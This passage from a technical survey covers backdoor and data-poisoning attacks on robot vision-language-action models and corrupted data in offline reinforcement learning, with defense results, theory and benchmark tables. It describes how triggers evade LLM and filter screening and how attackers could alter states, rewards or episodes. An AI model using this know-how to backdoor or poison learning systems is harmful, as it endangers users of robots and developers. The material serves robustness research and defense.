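| Fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 92.4% |
| Blurring | 72.6% | 91.0% |

Normal success fell too, so part of the reduction probably reflects a model that had become worse at handling objects in general.

Neither random noise added to the images nor random changes to the instruction had any effect on the BackdoorVLA attack against OpenVLA. A language model that screened instructions for triggers reduced the attack's success from 75% to 55%. A protective text placed before each instruction reduced success to zero, but the robot then failed every normal task as well.

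TrapVLA's phrases are harder to recognize than "\*magic\*". Liu and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to judge 37 clean instructions and 148 with trigger phrases, and it rated all 185 as clean. The filter ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less predictable, removed part of the trigger phrase in only four of the 148 instructions but altered 29 of the 37 clean ones. Replacing one word in each phrase with a synonym lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 percentage points on average. The backdoor still works after some changes in wording, and a user might activate it by accident.

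Image-based defenses did little against State Backdoor, whose trigger is the arm's starting pose rather than anything in the image. Guo and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded in 86% of trials when they compressed the images to 50% quality. Its success rate stayed above 90% when they removed up to 10% of the model's neurons. A system that returns the arm to a fixed pose before each task might block the trigger, unless the technician can change that pose too.

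Monitoring the robot's actions looks more promising against this attack. When Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated State Backdoor, Isolation Forest, the outlier detector that Lobo and colleagues also used, flagged 96% to 98% of the predictions made with the trigger. It flagged only 1% to 18% for the backdoors with an off switch, but two other tests caught those backdoors in the same datasets, one by detecting a shift in the distribution of actions and the other by repeating the triggered input to check whether the wrong movement returned. All of these tests need an input that contains the trigger, so they could stop a robot during an attack but would not reveal a backdoor beforehand.

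None of these defenses is designed to detect poisoned demonstrations. When the attacker supplies only data, checking whether each demonstration completes its instruction could be effective, because the harmful examples show the arm failing or doing something else. A person could watch a few hundred recordings and compare the recorded actions with the arm's movements. This check would miss clean-label poisoning, where the demonstrator completes the task.

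## How offline algorithms respond to corrupted states, actions, rewards and transitions

In a robot demonstration, an attacker can alter the observations, the instruction or the actions. An offline RL dataset also contains rewards and next states. Errors in each field affect the policy differently, so an algorithm may tolerate large errors in one field but fail after modest errors in another.

### How each error enters training

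IQL is a convenient example because it trains its Q-values and its policy separately. It moves Q(s, a) toward the target r + γV(s′), and the resulting values determine how heavily the policy weights each recorded action when copying it.

Suppose a row in a driving log shows a red light (the state), braking (the action), a reward of 1 and the car moving more slowly (the next state). If an error turns the light green, the policy learns to brake at green lights, because the state is its input. If an error replaces braking with accelerating, the policy learns to accelerate at red lights, and the Q-network attributes the safe outcome of braking to accelerating.

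A wrong reward shifts the target by the size of the error, which alters the weight the action receives but not the policy's input or the action it copies. A wrong next state also affects only the target, but the error can be much larger because V(s′) adds up many future rewards. If safe driving earns 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, a safe next state is worth 100 and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the altered next state shows a wrecked car worth 0, the target falls to 1. To cause the same drop by editing the reward, an attacker would have to lower it by 99 points, which a range check would catch.

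### Scores by field

Yang and colleagues corrupted one field at a time in the medium-replay datasets for the three walking robots, altering 30% of the transitions. In the random version, they changed next states by

ŝ′ = s′ + λ · std(s′),

where std(s′) is the standard deviation of each state variable across the dataset. They drew λ separately for each variable, uniformly between −1 and 1, so no variable moved by more than one standard deviation. They altered states and actions in the same way. For rewards, they substituted random numbers between −30 and 30, because offline algorithms tend to tolerate smaller errors.

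In the adversarial version, they again picked 30% of the transitions at random. They used Q-values trained on clean data to move each state, action or next state, within the same limits, to where its estimated value was lowest. For rewards, they reversed the sign.

The table gives D4RL scores averaged over the three robots, with random corruption first in each pair and adversarial corruption second. EDAC trains a group of Q-networks and relies on their lower estimates.

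| Algorithm | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.7 / 20.5 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 35.5 / 26.6 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 43.6 / 33.1 |
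| Decision Transformer | 51.1 / 50.2 | 20.7 / 13.4 | 60.9 / 56.8 | 51.1 / 50.2 | 46.0 / 42.7 |

Behavior cloning scored the same with corrupted rewards as with corrupted next states because it uses neither. Random errors in the actions barely changed its score because they largely cancel out, but adversarial errors cut it by more than half.

Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL withstands corrupted states, actions and rewards and fails mainly on corrupted next states. Their results with random corruption fit this conclusion better on Hopper than on the other robots. On Hopper, IQL scored 52.0 with corrupted states, 76.3 with corrupted actions and 69.7 with corrupted rewards, but only 1.3 with corrupted next states. With corrupted states, it scored 21.4 on HalfCheetah and 27.2 on Walker2d, whereas Xu, Gumaste and Singh measured 44.3 and 80.2 for IQL on clean versions of these datasets. IQL's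 average score with adversarially corrupted actions was also half its average with randomly corrupted actions.

EDAC performed best under random action errors, probably because its policy follows the Q-values rather than copying recorded actions. But errors in any other field ruined its performance on most robots. Yang and colleagues found that corrupting 10% of the transitions was enough to cause serious damage.

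An attacker could do more damage than the adversarial results show. CQL scored twice as high with adversarially altered states as with randomly altered ones, so the attack on states can be weaker than random noise. An attacker could also choose which transitions to alter, for example by TD error, as Qiu and colleagues did.

### Other datasets

IQL's weakness to corrupted next states depends on the dataset. On medium-expert data with the same random corruption, it scored 80.4 on HalfCheetah, 100.3 on Walker2d and 69.7 on Hopper. This is probably because half of these data come from an expert, so a policy that copies them with badly chosen weights can still perform well. Medium-replay data contain many poor actions, so IQL needs accurate values to avoid copying them.

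Results differed in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The robot receives a reward only for reaching the goal, so there is little genuine reward to outweigh false ones. Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the transitions in four of these tasks, with smaller changes to states and next states. IQL averaged 49.0 with corrupted actions, 18.1 with corrupted next states, 5.6 with corrupted rewards and 4.8 with corrupted states. Behavior cloning, EDAC and Decision Transformer scored zero under all four kinds of corruption.

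### Why copying recorded actions helps

IQL differs from CQL and EDAC in how it estimates values and how it trains the policy. To find out which difference matters, Yang and colleagues corrupted all four fields at once, each at a rate of 10%, on Hopper and Walker2d, and removed parts of IQL in turn.

Most of IQL's robustness comes from its weighted copying. Removing the expectile but keeping the copying lowered performance, though the policy still worked. Performance dropped almost to zero, well below behavior cloning, when the expectile was kept but the policy was trained to output the action with the highest Q-value.

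A policy trained to maximize Q-values can shift toward a single action whose value is overestimated. In IQL, a wrong value can only change the weights of actions in the dataset, though the change can still be considerable. Yang and colleagues set β to 3, so an error that raises an action's estimated advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

### Why corrupted next states do more damage

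Corrupted next states produce a heavy-tailed distribution of value targets, in which extreme targets are much more common than in a normal distribution. Yang and colleagues measured this on Hopper and Walker2d after training IQL. Corrupted next states made the tails much heavier, while corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution's shape. Returns were generally lower when the tails were heavier.

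Extreme targets matter because IQL trains its Q-values on squared error. A target wrong by 99 points contributes as much to the loss as 9,801 targets each wrong by 1 point, so a few rows can dominate training.

IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. This helps against most types of corruption because the two estimates tend to differ on corrupted records, and using the lower one reduces those records' influence. With heavy-tailed targets, however, repeatedly taking the lower estimate drives the values down without limit. A version of IQL with a single Q-network performed better under corrupted next states but worse under most other corruption. RIQL, a modified IQL that Yang and colleagues designed to handle extreme targets, raised the average score under next-state corruption from 18.6 to 57.6.

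The experiment may overstate this weakness for datasets whose rows are still in order. Yang and colleagues altered states and next states independently, so a developer could find the changes by checking whether each next state matches the state in the following row. If only the next states were corrupted, the developer could restore them from those rows.

### A theorem about IQL

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return IQL loses through corruption. With β = 1, the loss is at most

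(√(2M) · R / (1 − γ)²) · (√e₁ + √e₂) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N).

Here R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of transitions. M measures coverage and is smallest when the data best match the states and actions the policy would visit. The imitation errors e₁ and e₂ measure how closely the trained policy fits the weighted recorded actions in the clean and the corrupted data. They normally shrink as the dataset grows.

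The total corruption ζ is the sum of 2ζᵢ + log ζ′ᵢ over all rows. For row i, ζᵢ bounds how far corrupted rewards and next states move the value target, and ζ′ᵢ bounds the factor by which corrupted states and actions change the recorded probability of any action. Because of the logarithm, even a large ζ′ᵢ adds little to ζ.

If total corruption ζ grows more slowly than the dataset size N, both ζ/N and the loss from corruption approach zero. This assumption is plausible for occasional sensor faults that become rarer, but it fails for an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. Yang and colleagues note that a loss of order √ε remains if a share ε of the rows is corrupt, as in their own experiments with 30% corruption.

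The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2R/(1 − γ)² equals 20,000R, while two policies can differ in return by at most 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.0001.

A more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues assume IQL has already learned the optimal values. Corrupted next states disrupt that learning, so the theorem helps explain why the copying step is robust but does not cover IQL's main weakness.

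### How much loss is unavoidable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study what any algorithm could achieve when an attacker inspects a dataset and replaces a share ε of its transitions with arbitrary ones. In linear Markov decision processes with d features and episodes of H steps, every algorithm loses at least an amount of order dHε in the worst case, even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides how to distribute the data over states and actions.

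The proof relies on some state-action pair being rare. With 100 pairs, at least one has no more than 1% of the data. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the dataset can therefore alter a tenth of that pair's records and, by raising each of those rewards by 1, lift the pair's average by 0.1. If another pair's true reward lies halfway between the rare pair's original and altered averages, the learner cannot determine which pair is better, because the data look the same whether the rare pair's rewards are really that high or an attacker has inflated them. Whichever pair it chooses, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

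More data does not help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of it. In supervised learning, robust methods can keep the error from growing with the number of features, but an offline RL algorithm has to estimate many separate quantities from one dataset, and the attacker can concentrate the corruption on the one with the least data.

Coverage determines how close an algorithm can come to this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the data cover every state and action, value iteration with robust regression loses an amount proportional to ε/ξ, plus an error that vanishes with more data. In the tabular case, ξ is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. The algorithm works without pessimism and without being given ε. But the guarantee is useful only if ε is smaller than ξ, since otherwise the attacker could replace every record of the rarest pair.

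When coverage is only partial, the algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover. This requires pessimism and the value of ε or a close upper bound on it, and the loss grows with √ε instead of ε.

Zhang and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this last requirement. Suppose 1% of the records show action A, always with a reward of 1, and 99% show action B, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better, so an algorithm that learns well from clean data must choose it. But an attacker who controls 1% of the data could have produced the same records by changing all of A's rewards from 0 to 1. Choosing A would then earn 0.5 less on average than choosing B, even though the data cover B almost perfectly. An online learner could check A's reward by trying it a few more times.

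*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under partial coverage, corruption adds a loss of order ζ/n, with a factor that depends on coverage. Here ζ is the total corruption, measured by how far altered rewards and next states shift the value targets over n episodes. For linear Markov decision processes, the added loss becomes ζd/n, which matches the known lower bound. Earlier guarantees grew with the square root of ζ/n, which is much larger when ζ/n is small (0.1 when ζ/n is 0.01).

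The algorithm achieves this by giving less weight to records that differ greatly from the rest of the dataset, whose errors would have the most influence. It needs ζ as an input, and the data must cover the best policy. The analysis leaves out corrupted states and actions.

Yang and colleagues tested a practical version of this method, which adds the weights to an existing algorithm called MSG. Under random corruption, the weights doubled MSG's average score from 17.0 to 34.0, but IQL scored 43.6 without the weights, despite its weaker guarantee.

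### Sequence models and later tests

Decision Transformer had a higher average score than IQL under both random and adversarial corruption. It stores each state once, as part of a trajectory, so corrupting a state is the same operation as corrupting a next state, and its scores for the two are identical. Yang and colleagues attribute its strong results to its use of earlier steps, since a policy that reads several states depends less on any one of them.

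Corrupted actions lowered Decision Transformer's score to 20.7, below behavior cloning's. Decision Transformer takes past actions as input and also learns to predict new ones, so a wrong action may do harm both as an input and as a prediction target. Its zero scores on AntMaze are another reason not to treat sequence models as generally more robust.

Later work mostly agrees with the results for IQL. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) retrained IQL under the same random corruption, and it averaged 44.5, close to the original 43.6. IQL again scored lowest when next states were corrupted, averaging 17.6. They used the original code, so this is not an independent replication. Individual results differed widely between the two studies. With corrupted states, IQL scored 8.7 on Walker2d, compared with 27.2 originally,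 and 75.8 on Hopper, compared with 52.0.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) report that even robust algorithms fail when states, or several fields at once, are corrupted. This fits IQL's low scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Bad actions during data collection differ from false records. If the agent carries out a random action, the recorded next state is the true result of that action, so the data may be less useful but do not train the Q-network on false records. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones while generating data for two tasks. Its algorithm, DriftQL, did best at every level on a task with a cube. On a maze task, another algorithm, ReBRAC, did better at the lower levels, and DriftQL did better at 40%.

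### Fine-tuning online after corrupted training

Further training online might repair a policy that learned from corrupted data, because an online learner can test its mistakes. To examine this, He and colleagues took policies trained offline with 30% of transitions corrupted and trained them online for a million steps. The agent acted in a clean environment, but the program corrupted the same field as in the offline data in half of the new transitions as it stored them.

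The table shows IQL's scores, averaged over the three robots. RPEX is the method that He and colleagues propose.

| Corrupted field | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 35.3 | 24.9 | 40.7 |
| Actions | 67.0 | 83.4 | 93.9 |
| Rewards | 58.1 | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| Next states | 17.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped when actions or rewards were corrupted, but not when states or next states were. On Hopper with corrupted states, fine-tuning cut IQL's score from 75.8 to 36.1. RIQL's average score started higher than IQL's, at 58.4, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 54.9.

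He and colleagues trace part of the problem to the policy, which assigns small probabilities to many bad actions when trained on corrupted data. An offline evaluation that always takes the most probable action doesn't reveal this, but an agent that explores by sampling from the policy will sometimes take the bad actions. RIQL's policies had heavier tails than IQL's, which may be why RIQL benefited less from ordinary fine-tuning.

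RPEX builds on an existing method that freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy alongside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent is more likely to take the one with the higher Q-value. RPEX adjusts this choice by (Q − V)/π(a | s), within fixed limits. If an action is 2 points worse than average, the adjustment is −4 when the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, but −2,000 when the probability is 0.001. The agent therefore avoids actions that are both bad and improbable. Combined with RIQL, RPEX raised the average score from 58.4 to 75.2, although with corrupted states the score ended slightly below where it started.

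These gains may be hard to reproduce on a real dataset. He and colleagues used more updates per step when actions were corrupt and a different rule for training the policy when states were corrupt, but a developer with a poisoned dataset would not usually know which field the attacker had altered.

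## Why pessimistic offline reinforcement learning can succeed with wrong rewards

Several of the algorithms that Yang and colleagues tested still learned useful policies when 30% of the rewards were false. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward in a dataset and often found little or no drop in performance. Their explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm learns to stay where it has data, and that in some datasets a policy can do that only by performing the task fairly well.

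### Training on false rewards

Li and colleagues made three altered copies of each dataset, replacing the rewards with zeros in one, random numbers between 0 and 1 in another, and the true rewards with their signs reversed in the third. Hopper's true reward is one point per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The reversed rewards therefore penalize the robot for standing and for moving forward.

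They trained CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two have stronger theoretical guarantees and push down the estimated value of the policy's own actions as far as is consistent with the recorded data. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run, scored by the true reward. The table gives ATAC's D4RL scores.

| Dataset | Behavior cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
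|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
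| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper medium, ATAC did better with every kind of false reward than with the true one. It also beat behavior cloning by at least 38 points, so it was doing more than copying the data. On the three expert datasets, false rewards lowered its score by at most about 3 points.

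The other algorithms were less consistent. On Hopper medium, CQL scored 36.9 with random rewards and 89.0 with reversed ones, while Decision Transformer's scores stayed between 62.4 and 63.5 regardless of the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest this is because Decision Transformer does not explicitly maximize returns, so its stability needs a different explanation from ATAC's.

These scores are probably higher than a victim of poisoning would get. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, and for each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism. They then kept the setting with the best true score in the simulator, which a developer who has only the poisoned data could not do.

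### Why pessimism favors survival

Online learners often raise the values of uncertain actions to encourage exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the reverse of this rule, since it lowers a value in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), by Jin, Yang and Wang, does this directly. In the version that Li and colleagues use for a small example, the value of an action that appears n times in a state is

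Q(s, a) = average of (recorded reward + value of next state) − β/√n,

where β sets the degree of pessimism. An action that never appears gets the lowest value the algorithm allows.

Suppose a walking robot's log contains 100 short steps and 25 leaps, all starting with the robot upright. Every short step leaves it upright, but five of the leaps leave it tipping. A tipping robot always falls, and falling ends the episode. The developer has deleted the rows containing the falls, so no row begins with the robot tipping. All rewards are zero, β is 1, the lowest value is −10, and two steps remain.

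At the last step, a short step is worth −1/√100 = −0.1 and a leap −1/√25 = −0.2. An upright robot is therefore worth −0.1 at that point, and a tipping one is worth −10 because the log shows nothing it could do next. At the step before, the values are

- short step: −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2
- leap: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−10) − 0.2 = −2.28

The pessimistic learner always picks the short step, although no reward favors it, and never falls. A cloned policy that reproduced the recorded frequencies would leap in 20% of time steps and fall in 4% of all time steps, so it would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 100 time steps.

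Reversing the rewards makes no difference here. If each step truly earned 1 point and the log now shows −1, the short step is worth −2.2 and the leap −4.08, so the short step still has the higher value.

Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. It depends on taking an action's consequences into account, because the leap is well represented in the data but its consequences are poorly represented. Behavior cloning doesn't consider consequences, so it can copy a common action that leads to states the data do not cover.

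Episode lengths support this account. Recorded episodes in Hopper medium last 457 steps on average, and the cloned policy lasted 541. ATAC's policy lasted 808 steps when trained with the true rewards and almost exactly 1,000, the maximum, when all rewards were zero.

### When survival amounts to doing the task

Hopper mostly requires staying upright. Li and colleagues plotted each recorded episode's length against its score and found that the two are almost proportional in Hopper medium. They call this pattern length bias. It arises whenever a person or the simulator cuts bad episodes short.

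In a small grid-world example, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. Of the 500 recorded episodes, 100 follow the best route and 400 end when the agent touches the lava. Behavior cloning takes the most common action in each state, so it walks into the lava and earns −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm PEVI earns 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it trains on the true rewards or on zero, random or reversed ones. Only the successful episodes continue to the end, so the agent can stay among recorded states only by following them.

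Length bias is one form of what Li and colleagues call positive data bias. To define it, they give every state-action pair outside the data a cost of 1 and every pair inside a cost of 0. They then consider the policy that maximizes the false reward r̃ among policies with no expected cost, meaning those that never leave the data. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a class of false rewards if, for every r̃ in the class and every δ ≥ 0, each policy that comes within δ of solving this problem satisfies

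V(π*) − V(π) ≤ ε + O(δ).

Here V is the true expected return and π* is the best policy. The policy may fall short by δ both in its return under the false reward and in its cost. If ε is small, any policy that stays within the data and does well on a false reward also does well on the true one. If ε is zero, the bias is infinite.

Li and colleagues identify two other sources of bias. If the best policy generated all the data, a learner can stay within the data only by following that policy, so the bias is infinite for every bounded reward. The bias is also strong when the false reward ranks the policies supported by the data in the same order as the true reward.

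### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that pessimism and positive data bias together are enough. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The false rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for them.
- The data cover everything the best policy does, which guarantees that at least one policy can stay within the data indefinitely.
- Leaving the data slightly cannot bring a large gain. If κ(δ) is the most false return a policy can gain by incurring a cost of up to δ, then κ(δ) has an upper limit K and shrinks to zero as δ does. The data must also cover the policy that solves the constrained problem.
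- The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic. It must do nearly as well as any covered policy under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards inside the data and takes any value from −R to 1 outside, with R = K/δ + 2.

With high probability, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι), where ι = δ + κ(δ) + a term that vanishes as the dataset grows.

The discounted probability that the policy has left the data is at most ι.

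The proof relies mostly on the last assumption. One of the reward functions it covers subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the data. A policy that does well under that function cannot leave the data often, even though the algorithm was trained without the penalty.

The theorem allows any number of rewards to be false, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that any algorithm can lose return when an attacker alters a small share of them. The two results are compatible because the lower bound concerns the worst case, which positive data bias rules out. Positive data bias is therefore a strong assumption. Pessimism explains why the policy stays within the data, but the claim that staying there is good enough comes from the definition of bias.

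Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms can be pessimistic enough, but their proofs do not cover CQL, IQL or Decision Transformer. They also acknowledge that their theory does not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the data.

### What happens when the falls are deleted

Li and colleagues deleted the rows containing falls from the Hopper and Walker2d datasets before training on false rewards, as in the example with the leaps. They did this because a row marked as the end of an episode acts like a state that the agent can stay in forever, so a robot could have remained within the data by falling.

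The deletion could itself change the results, so they also trained on the true rewards without the falls.

| Dataset and algorithm | True rewards, falls kept | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero rewards, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Hopper medium, PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| Hopper medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
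| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Walker2d medium, PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d medium, IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

ATAC and PSPI did about as well without the falls, so the deletion does not explain their good scores on these datasets. It does explain much of why ATAC scored higher with rewards of zero than with the true rewards on Hopper's random dataset. ATAC scored 22.6 with rewards of zero and 5.6 with the true rewards, but 18.8 with the true rewards once the falls were deleted.

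The deletion caused the drop in performance for IQL and CQL. CQL collapsed on Walker2d even with the true rewards, so its collapse there isn't evidence of sensitivity to rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without any marked episode endings.

The experiments don't test false rewards on data that still includes falls, which is the combination a reward attacker would normally produce. Including the falls could change the outcome considerably. If every upright step earns −1, then 100 more steps add up to about −100 with little discounting, while a recorded fall earns −1 and ends the episode. Falling would then give the higher return, and the data would contain examples of actions that lead to it.

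Xu and colleagues edited only rewards, and their results are mixed. When they reversed every reward, CQL still scored 67.7 on Walker2d medium, far above the 14.5 that Li and colleagues report for reversed rewards without the recorded falls. But TD3+BC dropped to 16.9 on Hopper medium-expert, where ATAC, IQL and CQL all scored at least 88 in Li and colleagues' test. The algorithms and settings differ, so this is only weak evidence that the recorded falls mattered.

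### Datasets where false rewards do harm

If the explanation is right, false rewards should hurt most when a policy can stay within the data and still do badly. HalfCheetah fits this prediction. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length doesn't indicate how well it ran. On the medium dataset, all five algorithms scored close to behavior cloning or below it when trained on false rewards. Four of them scored lower than they did with true rewards, while Decision Transformer scored 43.0 with either.

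The HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset is more revealing because it combines data from a mediocre agent and an expert one. With reversed rewards, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4. Behavior cloning trained only on the mediocre agent's data scores 42.2. The reversed rewards seem to have steered the algorithms toward the mediocre agent's behavior, while pessimism kept them from doing much worse than that agent.

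The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways to stay upright. On the Hopper version, PSPI lasted the full 1,000 steps with true, zero and reversed rewards, but scored 101.4, 32.4 and 31.0 respectively. The policy learned to survive in all three cases, but learned to move forward quickly only with the true rewards.

More varied data can therefore make an algorithm more vulnerable to false rewards, even though it raises the best return the algorithm could reach with true rewards. This creates a tradeoff for developers, who usually want the widest coverage they can get.

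### Robot arms and safety tests

In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, a good policy should finish quickly, so longer episodes are worse. Li and colleagues recorded 110 episodes for each of 15 tasks, 10 by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise. They changed the simulator so that success ended the episode with a marker, while failed episodes stopped after 500 steps without one. A pessimistic learner treats the marked ending as a safe state to stay in and the unmarked stop as leading to states the data doesn't cover. Without the added marker, every episode would last 500 steps and this bias would generally disappear.

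The table gives success rates on new goals, averaged over the 15 tasks. Behavior cloning averaged 71%.

| Algorithm | True rewards | Zero | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision Transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Behavior cloning did about as well as the best algorithms did with true rewards, so these averages are weak evidence of how any algorithm uses rewards. Results on individual tasks are better evidence. On a peg-insertion task, behavior cloning succeeded in 58% of episodes, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. The reversed rewards were never negative, so the long failed episodes appeared to earn the most, but ATAC still avoided them.

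The theorem also implies that a policy trained only on safe states should remain safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated robot must complete tasks while avoiding hazards. They deleted every row with a safety cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC kept its safety cost within the benchmark's limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset stayed within the limit on 7.

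These runs used the true rewards, so they test the safety claim but not whether it holds with false rewards. On the circle tasks, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The method also depends on correct cost labels, which someone with access to the dataset could alter along with the rewards.

### Consequences for reward poisoning

Both random reward errors and more deliberate changes can be weak attacks on a biased dataset. The policy contrast attack, for example, works by making a bad policy look best, which requires data that support that policy. A strongly biased dataset supports no such policy, so the attack can work only when the bias is weak.

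Real algorithms may not stay as close to the data as this argument requires. When Xu and colleagues reversed every reward in HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC's score fell to 13.1, well below that of the mediocre agent in the data.

Bias also affects how to read robustness benchmarks. If an algorithm scores 90 on Hopper medium after an attack on the rewards, that may only mean that the dataset makes rewards unnecessary. Li and colleagues recommend training with false rewards as well as true ones, and they propose an estimate of the bias:

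J* / (J* − the lowest return with zero, random or reversed rewards),

where J* is the best achievable return. If D4RL scores stand in for returns and J* is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. An attack on rewards has much more room to show an effect on the second dataset. The estimate requires a simulator or some other way to measure true returns, so it is more useful to researchers than to a developer who has only the data.

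The score with zero rewards is a useful baseline for tests of reward corruption. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL scores 43.7 with true rewards and 36.1 with zero rewards. An algorithm that scores 40 there after reward corruption has lost about half of what the rewards contributed, even though its score is still more than 90% of the true-reward score. Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on medium-replay data, where the bias is relatively weak, so this objection applies less to their results than it would to results on Hopper medium.

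Researchers had noticed the problem earlier in work on learning rewards from human preferences. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) looked for tasks on which a constant reward was not enough. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that on many D4RL tasks, replacing all rewards with zero or another constant gave results similar to or better than those from the true rewards. They concluded that such tasks are unsuitable for evaluating learned rewards, and recommended highly varied data and data from several tasks instead. Fu and colleagues had built D4RL partly because earlier datasets failed to separate simple baselines from newer algorithms.

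An attacker who knows that a dataset is biased has good reason to leave the rewards alone and change which behavior the data support. They could delete the long successful episodes or add long episodes of bad behavior. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias conflicts with what the user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the desired behavior. A developer who discovered such an attack could not repair the dataset by correcting its rewards.

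## Training and screening methods that limit the damage without a guarantee

A developer who suspects tampering can limit the damage by changing how the policy learns from the data or by removing suspicious records before training, but neither approach guarantees how the policy will act. The most thoroughly tested training method is RIQL, the version of IQL that Yang and colleagues designed after finding that corrupted next states produce extreme value targets.

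### The three parts of RIQL

Like IQL, RIQL trains the policy by weighted copying of recorded actions, but it prepares the states and learns the values differently.

Before training, RIQL subtracts the mean from each state variable and divides by the standard deviation, calculating both from all states and next states in the dataset. This prevents a speed of 100 km/h from having more influence than a steering angle of 0.1 radians merely because the number is larger. Fujimoto and Gu had found that this normalization made little difference on clean data, but it improved IQL's performance in most tests with corrupted data.

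RIQL also replaces the squared error in the training of the Q-values with a Huber loss. If x is the difference between a target and the current estimate, the loss is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

A target's pull on the estimate keeps growing with distance under squared error, but under the Huber loss it stops growing once the distance exceeds the threshold δ. Suppose ten records have the same state and action, nine with a target of 10 and one with a target of 110. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, 20. With a Huber threshold of 1, the extreme target pulls the estimate Q up by 1, and each of the others pulls it down by its distance from Q. These pulls balance when 9(Q − 10) = 1, so Q is about 10.1.

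But if six of the ten targets are 110, the Huber loss is minimized at about 109.3. An attacker who controls most of the records for a rare state-action pair can therefore still set its value.

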